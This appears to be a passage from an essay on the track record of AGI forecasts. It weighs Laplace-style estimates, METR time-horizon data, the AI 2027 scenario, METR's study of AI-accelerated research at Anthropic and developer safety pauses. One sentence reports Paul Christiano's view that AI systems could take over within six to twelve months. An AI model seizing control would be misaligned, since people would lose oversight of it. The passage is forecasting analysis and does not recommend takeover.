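They used self-driving cars as evidence that AI struggles with rare situations, and noted that the technology had not affected taxi drivers' jobs. By 2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in several American cities. This removes one of their examples but doesn't refute their forecast, because they had written that commercial success within the decade would not surprise them. Their radiology example has held up better. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but hospitals still compete to hire them.

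Robot production is far below what a robot workforce large enough to transform the economy would require, which one estimate puts at about 40 million new robots a year. Manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, so output would have to double about every eighteen months until 2042 to reach that level. Simpler robots on wheels could do some of the work.

It is still uncertain whether AI will meet the cost condition. AI systems now do some programming tasks that take skilled people many hours, usually for much less than a programmer's wage. This suggests that useful intelligence can need far less computing than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to the brain, but programming is only a small part of "nearly all" valuable work.

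If a reader raises the probability for algorithms to 80 per cent, fast learning to 70, cost to 50, and chips and power to 70, and leaves the rest unchanged, the result is 4 per cent. That is eleven times the original figure but still below the judges' range. The recent evidence therefore weakens the claim that cheap AGI by 2043 is less than 1 per cent likely, but a forecaster can accept that evidence and still think cheap AGI by then is improbable.

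### How much to take off for disruption

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the risk from each kind of disruption by multiplying the chance that it happens by the chance that it would then delay AGI past the deadline. They assumed a 10 per cent chance of a severe depression within twenty years and a 50 per cent chance that it would cause such a delay, which gives 5 per cent. For war, they multiplied 40 per cent by 75 per cent to get 30 per cent.

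Most of the 40 per cent comes from the risk of conflict over Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips. In 2021 a group of forecasters with strong records gave a 14 per cent chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. If the risk stays constant, the chance over fifteen years is 36 per cent. The five years ended in July 2026 without such a conflict. That was the likely outcome under a 14 per cent forecast, so it is little evidence about the next fifteen years. The war with Iran did not visibly reduce investment in AI, but a war that closed TSMC's factories would be much harder to work around.

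The 75 per cent depends on how close to the deadline AGI would otherwise arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that if transformative AGI arrives before 2043, it will probably do so in the last five years. A three-year delay pushes 60 per cent of the possible dates past the deadline if they are spread evenly over those five years, but only 20 per cent if they are spread evenly over fifteen. A forecaster who expects AGI early should therefore make a smaller allowance for the same war.

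A forecaster also has to avoid counting disruption twice. The seventy years in Laplace's calculation already include two oil shocks, two collapses in AI funding, the 2008 financial crisis and a pandemic, so taking off more for ordinary slumps would count those delays again. But the record contains no war that destroyed the main source of the world's AI chips. Applying only the 30 per cent reduction for war would lower Laplace's 22 per cent to about 15.

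The allowance should also be larger for more distant forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's combined figures for war, pandemic and depression reduce the probability of a twenty-year forecast by 40 per cent. If we spread that risk evenly over the years, it reduces the probability of Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 by only about 7 per cent, but that of his forecast for 2045 by 39 per cent. A forecaster who gave each an even chance before allowing for disruption would lower the 2029 forecast to about 46 per cent and the 2045 forecast to about 31 per cent.

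## Does the record of failure apply to AI forecasts made now?

The old forecasts of human-level AI could only fail by being too early. Many recent forecasts name smaller milestones that AI systems have since reached, so they can also turn out to be too late. In the past five years, many forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but the best-known fast scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, as its forecasters acknowledged.

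### From three minutes to sixteen hours

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and later updates, the time horizon at 50 per cent success was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025. It was at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. The horizon therefore grew at least 270-fold in three years, doubling about every four and a half months, compared with every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

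METR says "at least" because it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the curve has levelled off since the spring of 2026.

Whitfill and colleagues calculated that on the old trend, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings beyond 16 hours, so at the recent pace they would reach that rate in mid-2027. But *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, gives a reason to expect a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They could do this because they started from a small base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget, spending on it can grow only about as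 fast as the whole budget.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, shows a similar pattern. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5, a gain of about 10 points a year, and then to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. This is a better test than fitting a curve to all the data at once, as von Foerster and colleagues did. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new technique can raise the pace once without causing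 it to rise again, much as the change from relays to chips did on Kurzweil's chart.

The largest surprise for forecasters has been AI's progress in mathematics. When Epoch AI launched its FrontierMath test in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to be unable to solve the hardest problems for at least several years. Epoch AI added a still harder set in July 2025, and the best system solved about 5 per cent of it. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of that set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

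These were problems with known answers. Armstrong and Sotala had put problems that need a new idea, such as the Riemann hypothesis, in a separate category because nobody can schedule a new idea. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the hypothesis by working with Claude, the company's AI model. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified. Soon afterwards Zvi Mowshowitz treated the proof as settled in *AI #196*, his weekly survey of AI news, and reported that Anthropic had cut it to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Such a check rules out gaps in the logic, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the checked statement is the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof holds, forecasters can no longer assume that a problem is beyond AI just because it needs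 a new idea.

### Experts who expected less

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts put the chance at 8.6 per cent, and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-range questions, put it at 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

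An event given an 8.6 per cent chance will sometimes happen, but both groups also underestimated AI on other tests in the same tournament. The institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts. In a 2026 report on AI research, it concluded from recent test results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

Prominent researchers have said the same about themselves. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, said researchers had once expected AI to take decades or even centuries, but that he now thinks it might take only a few years. The earlier expectation has had time to look wrong, but the newer estimate is too recent to test.

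These surprises all concern what machines can do. Most of the tests have answers that a computer can check, which also makes them easy to train for. The surprises are therefore weak evidence of how well experts predict changes in people's health or work.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows before the year ends.

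By the time the group published AI 2027, its members' forecasts were later than 2027, although many readers took that year as the group's forecast. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. They knew that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but thought it valuable to work through a specific case.

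The authors have since graded the scenario and found that AI moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace in 2025. In August 2026 they put the figure at roughly 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the measures and the method, and Kokotajlo used 75. At 75 per cent, a development that the scenario puts a year away takes sixteen months. This is a small error compared with Simon's, but the grading covers less than a year and a half, and people may be generous when they grade their own work, as Kurzweil was.

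The scenario did best on technology. A self-assessment describes its account of automated coding in early 2026 as very accurate. But in the scenario, China's government also merges the country's AI projects, which does not seem to have happened, and public attention to AI grows much faster than it has in the survey used for grading. Forecasters in the 1960s also predicted computers better than they predicted how people would respond to them.

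The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that at the end of 2025 a new version of the group's model put superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

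The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

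Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes. But when the same careful forecasters move their dates back by years and then forward again within eleven months, readers should treat the latest date as uncertain by at least the size of those shifts.

### The same word, different dates

Other forecasts made in 2026 are much later. The table gives what each one requires.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
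|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI does AI research better than the best people | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI's goal | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "general AI system" passes several tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
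| AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Some of the gap between the first row and the last comes from their definitions, since a machine could excel at AI research and still be poor at law or teaching. But definitions cannot explain the gap between the second row and the last, which reflects a real disagreement between the two groups about AI. Beating top experts is harder than beating nine in ten professionals, yet the AI Futures Project gives the harder event a substantial chance of happening more than twenty years earlier.

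The 2050 date is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and this condition makes the disagreement larger. The panel's median estimate of the chance of such agreement was 80 per cent. If half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent later. The panel's superforecasters gave 2047 on the same condition.

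In February 2025, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, was mid-2030 (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*). By July 2026 the median had moved more than two years later, although AI had improved enormously in the meantime. To qualify, a system must pass a robotics test as well as a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose the machine. Progress in mathematics and programming helps little with robotics, which could explain part of the delay.

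The panel and the Metaculus volunteers gave these dates before METR published new evidence in November, and some of them have probably changed their minds since. That month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the military news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

Paul Christiano, who developed much of the argument that AI could restart hyperbolic growth, was among those who gave warnings. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano thinks very rapid progress will begin very soon, and that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of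 2028.

### Does AI already speed up AI research?

These forecasters revised their views in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews with its employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the work.

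METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's best scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, according to a chart that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduces in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

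METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. Since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

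Anthropic had not reported a doubling before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The report on a later model gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy.

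The result depends partly on the baseline. If Anthropic's models had really been improving by 20 points a year before October 2025 instead of 15, the same recent rate would mean a speed-up of only 1.45. METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and between 1.1 and 2.9 when it varies its method. It suggests that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's cautions that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

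Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like a company that is speeding up.

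Employees' own estimates are much higher: in informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a similar survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

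Counting code avoids that problem, but more code may not mean more progress. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, coding tools alone must have at least doubled what a researcher achieves. Some of his colleagues disagree. One reader replied to Kwa that the extra code might add little if programmers can now test more ideas easily but find good ones about as often as before.

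### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

An intelligence explosion requires more than one doubling of the pace of progress. If Anthropic's index rises by another 29 points over the next year and the pace then stays the same, progress would be fast but would not keep accelerating, because each further gain of 29 points would also take a year.

If each gain of 29 points doubles the pace again, the second gain takes six months, the third takes three, and the endless series fits within two years. But if the first gain raises the pace by half, the second by a quarter, the third by an eighth and so on, the pace never exceeds 2.4 times its present level. The data up to October 2026 fit all three cases because they contain only one doubling.

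METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the study. It also found that employees use AI mainly as an assistant. People still direct the research, so the loop that Good described is not yet complete.

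Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of its completion in several ways. Extending the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its ability to choose which experiments are worth running, gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's record of how much research its AI systems can handle gives late 2027, and employees' estimates of their own productivity give mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to futures that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027, although adding an assumption about how little AI was helping in May makes the median later.

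The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them use METR's findings or Anthropic's reports about itself. If those are wrong, the dates will be wrong together. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. In September, Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers that had used tentative extrapolations to suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

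Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then grew less comfortable with his own position. He thinks a likely driver of the speed-up is the computing Anthropic uses for experiments rather than for training its main models. If he is right, the feedback is weaker than it looks, because part of the extra speed came from chips and will last only while the supply of chips keeps growing. Whitfill and colleagues similarly assume that computing for experiments is the limit on better algorithms.

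He also objects to the assumption that the system produced by automated AI research would soon surpass experts in other fields. METR's findings on how fast AI is automating AI research contain no evidence for or against this. Other fields may need data that a laboratory cannot generate on its own computers. Someone who believed before November that AI would get stuck when it moved beyond AI research has no new reason to change their mind.

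### When the developers stop

Nearly all the old forecasts described delay as the result of outside events, such as a slump or a war. But Axios, the Associated Press and Reuters reported that in 2026 OpenAI itself twice paused training of its most advanced models over safety concerns, and that it shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were unusual in allowing for deliberate slowing.

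These pauses caused delays of weeks. By the middle of November, OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the Epoch index, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. A company that pauses alone also leaves its rivals free to continue.

A joint slowdown would matter far more. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. METR's study covers the weeks before and after his call. It found that Anthropic's pace was highest in October, which suggests that the call had not yet slowed his own company.

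The possibility of a pause also makes forecasts harder to score. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if governments impose one and the predicted advances don't arrive in 2027, its forecast will be neither right nor wrong. The group's members are calling for a pause, much as von Foerster and colleagues published their doomsday date to argue for birth control. The no-slowdown condition is reasonable, but "substantial" is vague, and a few weeks' pause at one company should not excuse a miss.

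### Why this time may be different

Simon based his forecast on programs that proved theorems, and Vinge and Kurzweil based theirs on falling computer prices, but none of them could measure how close machines were to doing research. METR and Epoch AI now test AI systems on tasks of increasing difficulty, and the systems do part of the work of building their successors. A forecaster who projects these test results one year ahead is extrapolating much less than the three earlier forecasters did.

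Research inputs are also changing in a way they did not in earlier booms. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computing used for the largest training runs had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these raise effective computing more than tenfold a year, and better use of models after their main training might bring the total to thirtyfold. Growth near that rate could outpace the rising difficulty of research that Bloom and colleagues measured.

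MacAskill and Moorhouse think the result could be a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, to speed up less.

The theory that forecasters predict what they hope for does not fit the people raising the alarm in November. Most of them fear the event, and several had expected it later. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Fear can also bias a forecast, but a measurement deserves more weight when it surprises the people who made it.

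### Why the old record may still apply

The change of opinion in November rests mainly on one study of one company. If ten forecasters all move their dates after reading the same report, their changes are not independent evidence. The study also covers only one past year, so using it to forecast a date means extrapolating beyond what it measured.

AI has succeeded mostly in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, thinks superintelligence could be a year to eighteen months away, but in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* he calls AI's abilities "spiky" and points to its lapses in common sense. The theorem-proving programs that encouraged Simon had similarly uneven abilities.

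Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* lists other ways AI could disappoint people who expect it soon. Improvement may get harder near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from. AI systems may need to keep learning on the job, and written notes may not be enough for that. Computing power may run short in about 2028, and algorithms may depend on it more than most people think. None of these obstacles has stopped progress so far, but the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described did not stop the first AI programs either until researchers tried them on realistic problems.

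The record of failure counts most against claims about human life. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would prove the AI Futures Project's date right and arrive two years before Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. But doctors would still have to follow patients for years to learn whether a drug against ageing works, and the AI's arrival would not make firms reorganize around a machine they had just bought. On these matters, forecasters in 2026 have no measurement comparable to METR's and are in much the same position as Kurzweil was in 2001.
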